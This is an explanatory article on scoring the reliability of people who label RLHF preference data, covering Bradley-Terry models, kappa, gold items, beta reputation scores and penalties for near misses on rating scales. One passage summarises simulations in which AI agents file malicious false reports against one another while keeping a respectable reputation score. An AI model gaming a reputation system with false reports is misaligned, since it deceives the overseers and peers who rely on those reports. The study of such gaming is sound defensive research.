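# Rating the reliability of people who label AI preference data: reputation scores and gold-standard items

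## What are preference labels, and what makes a labeller reliable?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model, after it has learned to predict text, so that it produces responses people judge to be good. Labellers, most of them paid contractors, read a request with two or more responses and report which response is better. Each report is a preference label. Developers use these comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an open-ended request, but most people can compare two answers and pick one. Some labels are careless or mistaken and go into training with the rest, so developers look for ways to rate the labellers.

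### From a comparison to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) into four steps. Labellers rank the responses. The developer merges the rankings where several people have labelled the same item. A second model, the reward model, learns from the merged rankings to score any response. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards high-scoring responses. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model on the rankings without a separate reward model.

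A label can record more than which response the labeller preferred. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale without ties. Labels on these scales are ordinal, so some errors are larger than others. Much of this detail never reaches the reward model. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) let labellers at Anthropic state how strongly they preferred a response, then discarded the comparisons marked with the weakest strength and treated the rest as plain choices of equal weight. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers rate each response from 1 to 7 and rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt.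 A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs, so one inattentive ranking can put up to 36 comparisons into the training data.

Lambert points out that the preferred response is only better than the alternatives shown to the labeller, and that all of the responses may be wrong. A label is therefore right if the labeller chose the better response, even if that response is incorrect.

To turn choices into scores, both teams used a formula known as the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

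P(A > B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is −log P(preferred > rejected), which is small when the preferred response has a much higher score than the rejected one and large when it has a much lower score. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

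The formula has no term for the labeller. It assumes that everyone responds to the same underlying score, with some random noise. A 50–50 split therefore produces equal scores whether all the labellers were indifferent or half strongly preferred A and half strongly preferred B. The formula also gives careful and careless labellers equal weight. Suppose careful people would choose A 88% of the time, but accidents flip one label in five. The recorded rate for A falls to 73%, and the gap between the two scores that the reward model learns shrinks from 2 to about 1. A still ranks above B, and more labels would make that ranking more certain. Errors that most labellers share are worse because they can reverse the ranking, and more labels would then make the wrong ranking more certain.

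### Accuracy, agreement, self-consistency and effort

People who work with labels use the word "reliability" for at least four things. Accuracy is how often a labeller's answer matches an answer known or assumed to be correct. Agreement is how often it matches other labellers' answers. Self-consistency is how often the labeller gives the same answer when shown the same item again. Effort is whether the labeller read the responses and thought about them.

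Suppose seven people compare two responses to a request for a short Python function. Response A is three lines long and works. Response B is longer, has neat comments, and crashes on an empty list. Experts have run both and judged A better. Maya reads both responses carefully but misses the bug and picks B, as do four others. She picks B again when the pair comes back a month later. She does well on effort, agreement and self-consistency, but her answer is wrong. Tom runs the code and picks A, so he is accurate but in the minority. Luis always clicks the response on the left, which happens to be A. His answer is correct, but he made no effort and will contradict himself if the pair returns with its sides swapped.

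Errors like Maya's also occur in real data. Bai and colleagues told their labellers to reward honest responses but did not expect much fact-checking, and they found that the labellers often preferred responses containing broken web links.

Two people can agree often just by giving the same common answer to nearly everything. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa, (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the observed rate of agreement and c is the rate expected by chance, given how often each person uses each answer. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark for how models use remembered preferences, one labeller accepted all 200 item pairs in a set and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, which is exactly the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero. On a different question in the same study, agreement was 99.25% and kappa was 0.985. A raw percentage from one project is therefore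 not comparable with a kappa from another.

A developer can check for signs of effort without knowing any right answers. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on how AI agents handle private information, every labeller had to write a reason for each judgement. The researchers used a language model to score how specific the reasons were, reviewed labellers who gave many vague ones, and removed confirmed offenders along with all their labels. Maya would pass this check. Self-consistency matters for a different reason. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a person who answers the same question differently each time may hold no preference to report.

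A reputation score built on expert-checked items estimates a labeller's accuracy, which is the probability that they report the answer taken as correct. The score is meaningful only once someone has specified whose answer is taken as correct.

### Where wrong labels come from

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow from psychometrics and survey research a way of splitting the error in a label into parts. For labeller i, item j and occasion t they write

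error = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where βⱼ stands for the difficulty of the item, ρᵢ for the labeller's stable tendencies, and σᵢⱼₜ for whatever went wrong on that one occasion. For tasks that turn on judgement they also replace the single true answer μⱼ with a personal one, μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, in which δᵢⱼ is the labeller's settled departure from the common reading.

Carelessness is the most obvious source of error. In one example, a tired or distracted labeller marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true the first time and false the second. That slip counts towards σ. Errors from lack of knowledge recur, so they count towards ρ. For example, one labeller twice accepts a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, while another, who lacks the medical background, twice rejects it. Habitual carelessness also counts towards ρ. This makes it hard for a developer to decide whom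 to train for lack of knowledge and whom to dismiss for laziness, because a simple error rate doesn't distinguish between them.

Even attentive experts can label an ambiguous item inconsistently. "Oh, that's just perfect" may be praise or sarcasm, and a labeller who has to say whether it is offensive may answer differently each time. Sometimes the problem is the question rather than the text. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared labellers who gave one overall preference with labellers who judged helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement was 61.65% on the overall question, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Some of the apparent unreliability came from asking labellers to judge two things at once.

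When labellers disagree because their values differ, neither may have made a mistake. One person calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another does not, and each stands by their answer and gives it again the next time. A contested item is one on which careful, informed people disagree because their values differ. Whether a score measures reliability at all on such items is disputed.

Whether errors vary more between items or between labellers depends on what counts as an error. Chew and colleagues had four labellers judge whether one sentence follows from another in 500 items and write down their reasons. Two months later, the same four judged the pooled answers and reasons again. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, items differed more than labellers did (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale), and ambiguous items had about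 nine times the odds of a wrong label. When they counted only answers that the labeller later rejected, labellers differed far more than items did (1.19 and 0.05). Four people are very few for estimating how people differ, and the ninefold figure is somewhat circular because the measure of ambiguity came partly from the labels themselves. The task was also not preference labelling, but I see no reason why the definition of error wouldn't also affect how unequal labellers appear in preference data.

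### How developers have chosen and checked labellers

Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates for a team of about 40 contractors. The researchers flagged sensitive content in a set of texts and ranked model responses, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them on each task. They also scored each candidate's written answers to delicate prompts from 1 to 7, and asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. They used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking and 6 out of 7 for the writing, and made the final choice subjectively.

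The labellers who passed agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, from the same vendors but without any screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. The second group was there to show whether the model also pleased people who had not trained it, so this was not a controlled test of screening. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that choosing labellers who agree with the researchers makes them agree more with each other. Researchers on an earlier summarisation project agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a 75% cutoff required roughly as much agreement as experts reach, at least on that task.

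Bai and colleagues instead selected labellers by their writing. They conjectured that people who write well and hold interesting conversations with a model would also judge its responses well, and writing was easier to spot-check than labels. They looked at the roughly 20 most prolific workers, who together produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. They banned a few people for very poor work but did not filter anyone by agreement. When they later checked about 320 comparisons, researchers and labellers agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They suspected that these comparisons were unusually hard. Their largest reward model, trained on these same labellers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the labellers did. One plausible reason is that training on many labels averages out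 individual mistakes. If so, low agreement on single labels is weaker evidence of a poor reward model than it might seem.

Coyne attributes the contrast to the teams' different purposes. On this reading, the OpenAI team wanted labellers to apply the researchers' judgement to cases the researchers had no time for, so a labeller who departed from that judgement had made a mistake. The Anthropic team treated labellers' judgements as independent evidence about what is helpful or harmful, and filtering labellers by agreement with the researchers would have made that evidence less independent.

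More recent practice is hard to study because, according to Lambert, no open model as of 2026 comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. He names the HelpSteer datasets from the chip maker NVIDIA as the largest recent releases. In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), agreement between labellers on helpfulness began at a kappa of 0.465. Clearer guidelines, human reviews, keeping only the three most similar ratings of each response, and removing labellers whom the vendor deemed "untrusted" or who often disagreed with others raised it to 0.706. Dropping the roughly 10% of samples with the widest remaining disagreement raised it to 0.791. In total, the vendor and the researchers discarded about half of the annotations.

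In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied much the same method to more than 40,000 comparisons, with over 6,400 labellers from 77 countries and regions. They recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions, software engineers for code, and fluent speakers for other languages. Three to five people judged each pair of responses on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two to justify their score. The researchers kept the three labels closest to one another, dropped the item if those three still differed by more than 2 points, and otherwise rounded their average.

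Suppose five people answer 2, 2, 1, −2 and −3. The procedure keeps the first three, averages them to 1.67 and records a 2, "Response 2 is better". The final label doesn't show that two of the five preferred the other response, one of them strongly. The companion paper, *HelpSteer3* (2025), defends dropping outliers because, in an early inspection of helpfulness feedback, they "tend to be mistaken". That may well be true in its example, where one labeller disagrees with four, but it is much less obvious when two disagree with three. The dataset's weighted kappa, a version that penalises large gaps more heavily, is 0.89, but it covers only the labels left after filtering, and removing labels that disagree necessarily raises agreement. In the Python example, the filter would keep Maya and discard Tom.

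### Hiding gold items in the work

When most labellers share an error, a developer needs answers from outside the group to catch it. Gold items, which experts answer in advance, provide those answers. The developer mixes these items into the labellers' ordinary work without identifying them. The developer then scores each labeller by comparing their answers on the gold items with the experts', and acts on the score.

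*DARC* (2026), a paper on choosing model responses when people disagree about them, describes a scheme for checking labellers in its human evaluation. About 10% of the items are checks, placed at random. Some are attention checks, which test whether the labeller is reading, and the others are gold items, which test whether the labeller applies the rating rules as intended. A rating passes a gold item if it falls within a set tolerance of the gold answer. The researchers exclude anyone who fails more than about two attention checks or falls outside the tolerance on more than about 20% of gold items, discard their affected labels, and give the items to someone else. Other developers could respond more mildly by retraining the labeller or giving the labels less weight.

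All of this depends on having enough gold items whose answers experts can defend. Under the *DARC* scheme, a labeller who labels 200 items sees about ten gold ones and is excluded after three misses. Ten answers are weak evidence of how reliable someone is. A fixed cutoff treats three misses in ten the same as thirty in a hundred, whereas a beta reputation score also accounts for how many answers the rate is based on.

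## How does a beta reputation score work?

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, designed the score for online trading, where people must decide whether to send money or goods to strangers. They wanted a score with a basis in statistics, whereas sites such as eBay just added up their users' ratings. After each transaction, the two traders rate each other. A central service keeps a running total of each trader's good feedback, r, and bad feedback, s, and uses the totals to predict how the trader will behave next time. A developer can rate labellers the same way by counting each correct gold answer as good feedback and each wrong one as bad.

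Because traders judge each other, Jøsang and Ismail give less weight to feedback from people whose own reputations are poor. This step is unnecessary with gold items, since all the feedback comes from the experts who set the answers. Jøsang and Ismail also treat a reputation as one party's view of another and deny that an objective reputation exists. In the same sense, a labeller's score is their reputation with the experts.

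### From counts to a score

Let p be the labeller's reliability, which here means the probability that they give the experts' answer to a gold item. Nobody can observe p directly. Before the labeller has answered any gold items, a uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If the answers are independent, a labeller with reliability p produces a particular sequence of r good and s bad answers with probability pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability. The prior is flat, so the result keeps the same shape:

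f(p) = pʳ(1 − p)ˢ / B(r + 1, s + 1)

The denominator is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. Statisticians call this curve the beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1, or Beta(r + 1, s + 1) for short. The reputation score is its mean:

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The score is also the probability that the labeller will answer the next gold item correctly, given their record so far. The formula works as though every labeller had started with one good answer and one bad one. These two imaginary answers pull the score strongly towards 0.5 when the record is short and barely affect it when the record is long.

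Jøsang and Ismail give the example of seven good outcomes and one bad one, which produce a score of 8/10, or 0.8. This is the average of the distribution, although they describe it as the most likely value. The most likely value is 7/8, or 0.875, where the curve peaks.

### How sure is the score?

The variance of the distribution is m(1 − m)/(n + 3), where m is the score and n is the number of gold answers. Its square root, the standard deviation, shrinks as answers accumulate. Jøsang and Ismail publish only the mean, but a developer can also compute a lower credible bound from the same distribution. The labeller's reliability exceeds each bound below with 95% probability.

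| Gold answers correct | Plain average | Score | Standard deviation | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.194 | 0.368 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.077 | 0.762 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.900 | 0.864 | 0.072 | 0.729 |
| 180 of 200 | 0.900 | 0.896 | 0.021 | 0.859 |

If a developer ranks labellers by score, a newcomer with 10 correct answers out of 10 places above a veteran with 180 out of 200. Ranking by the lower bound puts the veteran first. A newcomer who makes no mistakes overtakes this veteran after 8 gold answers when ranked by score and after 19 when ranked by the lower bound.

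The lower bound makes sense when a wrong label would do serious harm, for example on medical questions, but newcomers then get little work and so few chances to prove themselves. Tan and Yu (2023), in *Hire When You Need to*, describe the same problem in federated learning, where many data owners train a shared model without handing over their data. If participants need a minimum reputation, newcomers can't build one, and anyone who falls below the minimum can't recover. Their scheme first chooses participants mainly on price, then gives reputation more weight as evidence accumulates. A labelling project could similarly reserve some ordinary work for people with short records.

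When deciding whom to dismiss, a developer should instead give the labeller the benefit of the doubt. Suppose labellers must get at least 80% of gold items right, roughly the *DARC* standard. If a labeller misses three items out of ten, there is still a 16% chance that their reliability is above 0.8. If another misses thirty out of a hundred, the chance is below 1%. A developer who dismissed people only when this chance fell below 5% would keep the first labeller and dismiss the second.

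### The settings, and one bad day

The basic formula leaves several choices to the developer. Suppose Nadia has answered 180 of 200 gold items correctly, then works a day with a fever and gets only four of ten right. The basic formula lowers her score from 0.896 to 0.873. Under other settings, the size of the drop depends on what the developer assumes about labelers like her.

One of these choices is the prior. A developer can replace the two imaginary answers with a good ones and b bad ones, which gives a score of (r + a)/(r + s + a + b). If earlier labellers averaged 85%, for instance, 17 good and 3 bad answers would start everyone at 0.85. This prior carries as much weight as 20 real answers, but it hardly affects Nadia, whose score falls from 0.895 to 0.874. It would matter much more if she had the fever on her first day, because a newcomer with four correct answers out of ten scores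 0.417 under the uniform prior and 0.700 under this one. It also raises the score of someone who clicks at random and gets five of their first ten right, from 0.5 to 0.733.

A forgetting factor makes old answers count for less. Before adding each new answer, the developer multiplies both running totals by a number λ between 0 and 1. Jøsang and Ismail introduced the factor because traders can change their behaviour, and Tan and Yu's score for data owners also includes it. With λ = 0.95, an answer loses half its weight after about 14 more, and the total weight of the evidence levels off at the equivalent of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 new answers, so even a perfect labeller can't score above 21/22, or about 0.955. At λ = 0, only the latest answer counts, and the highest possible score is 2/3.

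Forgetting makes Nadia's bad day lower her score much more. A labeller who is steadily right 90% of the time has a score of about 0.864 under λ = 0.95. If Nadia's six misses are spread evenly through the day, her score drops to 0.68. It also recovers quickly, regaining half the loss after about 14 gold answers at her usual standard. Forgetting is useful when a labeller gets permanently worse. If Nadia's accuracy fell to 60% and stayed there, her score after 50 more gold answers would be about 0.84 without forgetting and 0.61 with it. However, forgetting also makes the score noisier, because a score based on 20 answers' worth of evidence typically moves by about 0.04 through luck alone. Old answers lose weight only when new gold answers arrive, so someone who returns after six months away keeps their old score.

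If labellers have a separate score for each topic, a bad day lowers only their scores for the topics it involved. Say Nadia got 143 of 150 writing items right and 37 of 50 coding items. Her overall score is 0.896, but she scores 0.947 on writing and 0.731 on code. If all ten items on the bad day were about code, her coding score falls to 0.677 and her writing score doesn't change. *Trustworthy Active Learning through Reputation and Weighted Voting Mechanisms* (2025) similarly gives image labellers a separate reputation for each class of image, but all of its annotators are simulated and their reputations are plain averages of accuracy and agreement with peers.

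Splitting the record by topic also leaves less evidence for each score. If 200 gold answers are spread evenly over ten topics and a labeller gets 90% of them right, the standard deviation of the labeller's score rises from 0.021 overall to 0.072 on each topic. One compromise is to use the labeller's overall record to set the prior for each topic. A new topic score then starts near the overall score and can move away from it as the labeller answers more gold items on that topic.

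The last setting makes a bad answer count for more than a good one. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, compared several versions of this idea in simulations where AI agents compete and can report one another for breaking rules. A small language model checks the reports, and each agent has a beta score for how reliable its reports are. The prior is two good reports and one bad, so every agent starts at 2/3. The basic version, RepVote, counts valid and false reports equally. An agent that files false reports at a steady rate q then ends up with a score of 1 − q, so it can mix malicious reports with true ones and still keep a respectable score.

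Ye and Steinhardt considered two ways to penalize false reports more heavily. The first counts each false report k times, so the score settles at (1 − q)/(1 + (k − 1)q), where q is the share of reports that are false. With k = 3, an agent whose reports are half false ends up at 0.25 instead of 0.5. The second, EscRepVote, increases the penalty each time, counting the first false report as 3 bad ones, the second as 6 and the third as 9. Under this rule, any steady rate of false reports eventually drives the score to zero. An agent that files 300 reports can keep its score at or above the starting level with roughly 100 false ones under RepVote, which counts each false report once, 43 under the fixed triple penalty and 10 under the escalating penalty. EscRepVote separated good agents from bad ones better than RepVote in 10 of 12 combinations of environment and adversary.

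The same rules look much harsher when applied to Nadia. If each wrong answer counts three times, with a uniform prior, her score is 0.748 even before the bad day and 0.701 after it. Under the escalating penalty, it is 0.223 before and 0.149 after. An escalating penalty suits agents who file false reports deliberately and could stop. Honest labellers can't avoid every mistake, so the rule would eventually ruin the score of anyone with a steady error rate, however low.

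Even the fixed penalty stops the score from estimating the probability of a correct answer. If wrong labels do more harm than right ones do good, a developer can instead leave out the penalty and require a higher score for important work. This gives much of the same protection, and a score of 0.9 still means an estimated 90% chance of a correct answer.

### From scores to votes

When several people label the same item, a developer can use their scores to weigh their votes. Suppose one of two responses, A or B, is better, and each is equally likely to be the better one before anyone votes. A labeller with reliability p picks A with probability p if A is better and 1 − p if B is better. Their vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and a vote for B divides the odds by the same amount. If the labellers' errors are independent, the developer can multiply these factors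 together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, and each vote gets the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

The developer adds the weights of the votes for A, subtracts the weights of the votes for B, and chooses A if the total is positive. For a beta score with a uniform prior, the weight simplifies to ln((r + 1)/(s + 1)). Before her bad day, Nadia's weight is ln(181/21), or 2.15. A labeller with 18 correct answers out of 20 has a weight of 1.85, and one with 2 out of 2 has a weight of 1.10. A plain average would put that last labeller's accuracy at 100% and so give them infinite weight, and their vote would outweigh everyone else's.

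The mean is the right value to use here, even for newcomers, because it is the probability that the labeller gets any one item right, given the developer's uncertainty about p. Using the lower bound would penalise a short record twice.

Log-odds weights can produce a different winner from adding up raw scores. Suppose one labeller with a reliability of 0.9 picks A and two with a reliability of 0.7 pick B. Raw scores favour B by 1.4 to 0.9. Log-odds weights favour A by 2.20 to 1.69, which makes the probability that A is better 62%. If a third labeller with a reliability of 0.7 also picks B, B becomes more likely to be better. *Coping with Unreliable Workers in Internet-based Computing* (Christoforou, Fernández Anta and colleagues, 2018) and *Trustworthy Active Learning through Reputation and Weighted Voting Mechanisms* both use raw reputations as weights. Under that method, someone who answers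 at random still has more than half the influence of someone who is right 90% of the time.

Log-odds weighting gives a random labeller's vote zero weight. A labeller with p = 0.5 is equally likely to pick A whether A or B is better, so their vote provides no evidence, and ln(0.5/0.5) is zero. Luis, who always clicks the response on the left, would also end up near 0.5 if the developer randomised the sides.

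The weight is negative when reliability is below 0.5. A labeller with a reliability of 0.3 is wrong 70% of the time, so their vote for A is as strong evidence for B as a vote for B from someone with a reliability of 0.7. A developer could in principle reverse such a person's labels and use them. The most likely candidates for this are people who misread the instructions, for example by treating 1 as the best rating when it is the worst.

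Reversing a labeller's votes is risky when their record is short. Someone who misses their first two gold items scores 0.25 under the uniform prior, which is low enough to reverse their votes. With the prior based on earlier labellers, the same person scores 0.77 and their votes count normally. Before reversing any votes, the developer should ask the labeller how they read the scale, which takes little effort. The heavier penalties from the previous section can also cause accidental reversals. Nadia chooses correctly nine times out of ten, but her score of 0.223 under the escalating rule would reverse her votes.

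The formula assumes that the labeller is equally reliable whichever response is better, that reliability on gold items carries over to ordinary ones, and that there are only two options. With four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, so a labeller who is right half the time does provide information. If their errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, their weight becomes ln(3p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.25. If they tend to confuse particular options, the developer needs a confusion matrix instead of a single score, showing how often the labeller gives each answer for each true answer.

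Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. In the earlier Python example, five of the seven labellers chose the broken response. If all seven had scores of 0.75, the formula would put the odds at 27 to 1 in favour of the broken response. But if all five missed the bug because they read the code without running it, their votes together are worth little more than one. Counting them as a single vote against the other two changes the odds to 3 to 1 in favour of the working response.

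Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, address a similar problem among AI agents that debate a question and then vote on the answer. Their system limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same language model, because such agents don't provide independent evidence. When no agent was malicious, the system reached 66.75% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems, 7.5 percentage points above the best alternative. The alternatives included Jøsang and Ismail's score. The system also checks each answer for quality and suspicious behaviour, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the limit contributed. A labelling project could try a similar limit on people who trained together or work from the same checklist.

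### Other ways to keep score

The simplest alternative to the beta score is the plain average, r/(r + s). The two are nearly identical for long records, but for short ones the average can easily be 0 or 1. The average also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on.

An exponential moving average gives recent answers more weight. After each gold item, the new value is 0.95 times the old value, plus 0.05 if the answer was right. For a long record, this equals the beta score with forgetting, without the prior's pull towards 0.5. Nadia's moving average falls from about 0.90 to 0.70 on the bad day, while her beta score with forgetting falls from 0.86 to 0.68. In practice, the two differ mainly at the start, when the moving average depends heavily on its starting value and doesn't account for how many answers it is based on.

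A much stricter rule comes from BOINC, a platform through which volunteers lend their computers' spare time to scientific projects such as SETI@home. If a computer has a good enough record, BOINC can send it a job without sending the same job to other computers to compare results. In the version that Christoforou and colleagues adapted, a computer's reputation is zero until it has returned ten correct results in a row. After that, its reputation is 1 − 1/streak, where the streak is the number of correct results since the last wrong one, and a wrong result resets it to zero. This is reasonable for calculations with one right answer, because a wrong result probably means a fault or tampering. But a labeller who is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of getting any given ten gold items in a row right, so their reputation would be zero about two-thirds of the time.

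An older BOINC rule, in the same adaptation, tracks an estimated error rate that starts at 0.1. Each correct result multiplies the estimate by 0.95, and each wrong one adds 0.1. The reputation is zero while the estimate is above 0.05, so a newcomer needs 14 correct results to raise it above zero. One wrong result then sends it back to zero, and raising it again takes at least 14 more correct results.

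Christoforou and colleagues compared both BOINC rules with two others. Their linear rule is the beta score with a uniform prior. Their exponential rule halves a worker's reputation with every wrong answer and never raises it. They simulated nine workers doing tasks with a single correct solution, and a coordinator that sometimes checked the answers by doing the task itself. When five workers turned malicious after 500 rounds, the beta score adapted best, because the loyal workers' scores kept rising while the others' fell. The exponential rule did better in other tests. When only one worker earned enough to make honest work worthwhile, only the exponential rule eventually gave the coordinator consistently correct answers with little checking.

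These results are a poor guide to how the rules treat honest mistakes, because honest workers in the simulations never make any. Every wrong answer there is a sign of cheating, which favours severe rules. The table below applies the rules to Nadia, who is honest and wrong 10% of the time. For the rules that give recent answers more weight, it uses her typical score before the bad day, with that day's misses spread evenly.

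| Rule | Before the bad day | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Beta score, uniform prior | 0.896 | 0.873 |
| Beta score, prior of 17 good and 3 bad answers | 0.895 | 0.874 |
| Beta score, forgetting factor 0.95 | 0.864 | 0.681 |
| Beta score, wrong answers count three times | 0.748 | 0.701 |
| Beta score, escalating penalty | 0.223 | 0.149 |
| Plain average | 0.900 | 0.876 |
| Exponential moving average | 0.900 | 0.699 |
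| Current BOINC rule, as adapted | 0, or at least 0.9 | 0 |
| Exponential rule, halving each time | almost 0 | almost 0 |

For a project that employs people like Nadia, the beta score with mild forgetting and a prior drawn from past labellers looks like a sensible starting point. This recommendation is based only on the arithmetic, because none of these papers tests the formula on human labellers. Tan and Yu apply it to data owners in federated learning. Ye and Steinhardt apply it to AI agents, as do Zhang and colleagues.

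So far each gold answer has been either right or wrong. Jøsang and Ismail also allow a single transaction to add fractions to both totals, such as 0.5 to r and 0.5 to s if the transaction was partly satisfactory. A developer could use this to give partial credit to a labeller who rates a response 6 when the experts rated it 7.

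## How should near misses on a rating scale be penalised?

When experts rate a response 7 out of 7, a labeller who answers 6 has made a much smaller mistake than one who answers 1. A beta score that counts only right and wrong answers treats the two alike. A distance-weighted penalty charges for the size of the gap. On a scale with K points,

penalty = (|answer − gold| / (K − 1))^q

The largest possible gap is K − 1, so the penalty lies between 0 and 1. The developer adds 1 − penalty to the total of good answers, r, and the penalty itself to the total of bad ones, s. The exponent q controls how steeply the penalty rises. A two-step miss is penalised twice as heavily as a one-step miss when q = 1 (a linear penalty), and four times as heavily when q = 2 (a quadratic penalty).

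### One record under three penalties

Omar rates responses from 1 to 7 and has answered 14 gold items, two for each point on the scale. He matched the experts on eight of them, missed four by one step, one by two steps and one by four steps.

If only exact matches count, he has 8 good answers and 6 bad ones, and his score with a uniform prior is 9/16, or 0.563. Under the linear penalty, his misses add up to 10 steps, so s is 10/6, or 1.67, and his score is 0.833. Under the quadratic penalty, the squared gaps add up to 24, so s is 24/36, or 0.67, and his score is 0.896.

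Grace answers the same items and matches the experts on 12. On the other two she reads the scale upside down, answering 7 for a 1 and 1 for a 7. Both misses receive the maximum penalty under every rule, so her score is always 0.813. She ranks far ahead of Omar under exact matching, just behind him under the linear penalty, and well behind him under the quadratic penalty.

Whether Omar or Grace should rank higher depends on how the ratings are used. If a developer averages three people's ratings of each response, one of Grace's slips moves the average by two points, while a one-step miss moves it by a third of a point, which favours a steep penalty for large misses. But the quadratic rule penalises one full-scale slip as much as 36 one-step misses, a heavy penalty for briefly confusing the two ends of the scale. With a tolerance like the one in the *DARC* scheme, set at one step, Omar and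 Grace tie because each passes 12 of the 14 items.

### Fractions of an answer

Adding fractions to r and s is convenient, but it isn't an exact application of Bayes' rule. The beta formula multiplies the prior by the probability of each observed answer, which is p for a right answer and 1 − p for a wrong one. For a rating that earns a credit of 5/6, it multiplies by p^(5/6) × (1 − p)^(1/6), which isn't a probability. For example, if the gold answer is 1, the seven possible ratings earn seven different credits. At p = 0.5 the factor for each rating is 0.5, so the seven factors sum to 3.5, whereas probabilities would sum to 1.

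With partial credit, the score is still the labeller's average credit, pulled slightly towards 0.5, but the beta distribution usually overstates the uncertainty around it. It treats each near miss as if a coin toss had turned it into a full success or a full failure. For a given average, credits vary most when they are all 0 or 1, so real near misses vary less than the beta distribution assumes. If Omar kept up his pattern for 140 gold items, the beta distribution would put the standard deviation of his linear score at 0.028, while the actual spread of his credits implies about 0.016. A developer who relied on the beta figure would be slow to trust good labellers and slow to dismiss bad ones. If a labeller's misses come in clusters, for instance on one bad day, both figures can be too small.

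Developers also should not use partial-credit scores to weight votes, because the log-odds formula for doing so needs the probability of a right answer. Omar's quadratic score of 0.896 is the same as Nadia's before her bad day, yet he gave the experts' answer eight times in fourteen and she gave it nine times in ten.

A Dirichlet reputation score handles the fractions properly by counting each size of miss separately. On a 7-point scale a labeller can be off by anything from 0 to 6 steps, which makes seven counts. If the prior spreads two imaginary answers evenly over them, the estimated probability of a k-step miss is

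(nₖ + 2/7) / (n + 2)

where nₖ is the number of k-step misses so far and n is the number of gold answers. The Dirichlet distribution extends the beta distribution to more than two categories. Each gold answer adds exactly 1 to a single count, so the developer never has to split an answer. To get a score, the developer multiplies each estimated probability by the credit for that size of miss and adds up the results. For Omar's 140 answers this gives 0.876, the same as the linear beta score, but with a standard deviation of 0.016.

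The separate counts also let a developer change the penalty later without losing any evidence, but 14 answers spread over seven categories leave most categories almost empty. The result also depends somewhat on the choice of gold items, since nobody can miss a gold answer of 4 by more than three steps. Keeping separate counts for each gold answer would remove that problem but would require a full confusion matrix.

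### Credit for always answering 4

The more serious weakness of distance penalties is that they reward people for staying in the middle of the scale. If the gold answers are spread evenly from 1 to 7, someone who always answers 4 is never more than three points off. Their average credit is 0.71 under the linear penalty and 0.89 under the quadratic one, while someone who clicks at random averages 0.62 and 0.78, respectively. Under exact matching, both average 0.14.

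A chance correction removes this free credit:

corrected score = 1 − (average penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

To find the expected penalty, the developer pairs every answer the labeller gave with every gold answer, including those for other items, and averages the penalties. Someone who always answers 4 gets a corrected score of 0, because reshuffling identical answers changes nothing and the observed and expected penalties are therefore equal. Perfect agreement gives 1. The expected penalty has to come from the labeller's own mix of answers. If the developer used a random clicker's average penalty instead, always answering 4 would still score 0.25 under the linear penalty and 0.5 under the quadratic one.

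This corrected score is called weighted kappa. It usually measures agreement between two labellers, but here the experts replace one of them. It reduces to ordinary Cohen's kappa with the exact-match penalty.

| Measure | Omar | Grace | Always answers 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score, exact match | 0.563 | 0.813 | 0.188 |
| Beta score, linear | 0.833 | 0.813 | 0.688 |
| Beta score, quadratic | 0.896 | 0.813 | 0.840 |
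| Kappa, exact match | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Kappa, linear | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Kappa, quadratic | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0 |

The quadratic beta score ranks the person who never reads anything above Grace, who is exactly right on 12 of 14 items. Quadratic kappa correctly ranks Grace higher but still penalises her severely for two slips. Linear kappa looks like the better default for rating individuals, at least where occasional slips of this kind are likely.

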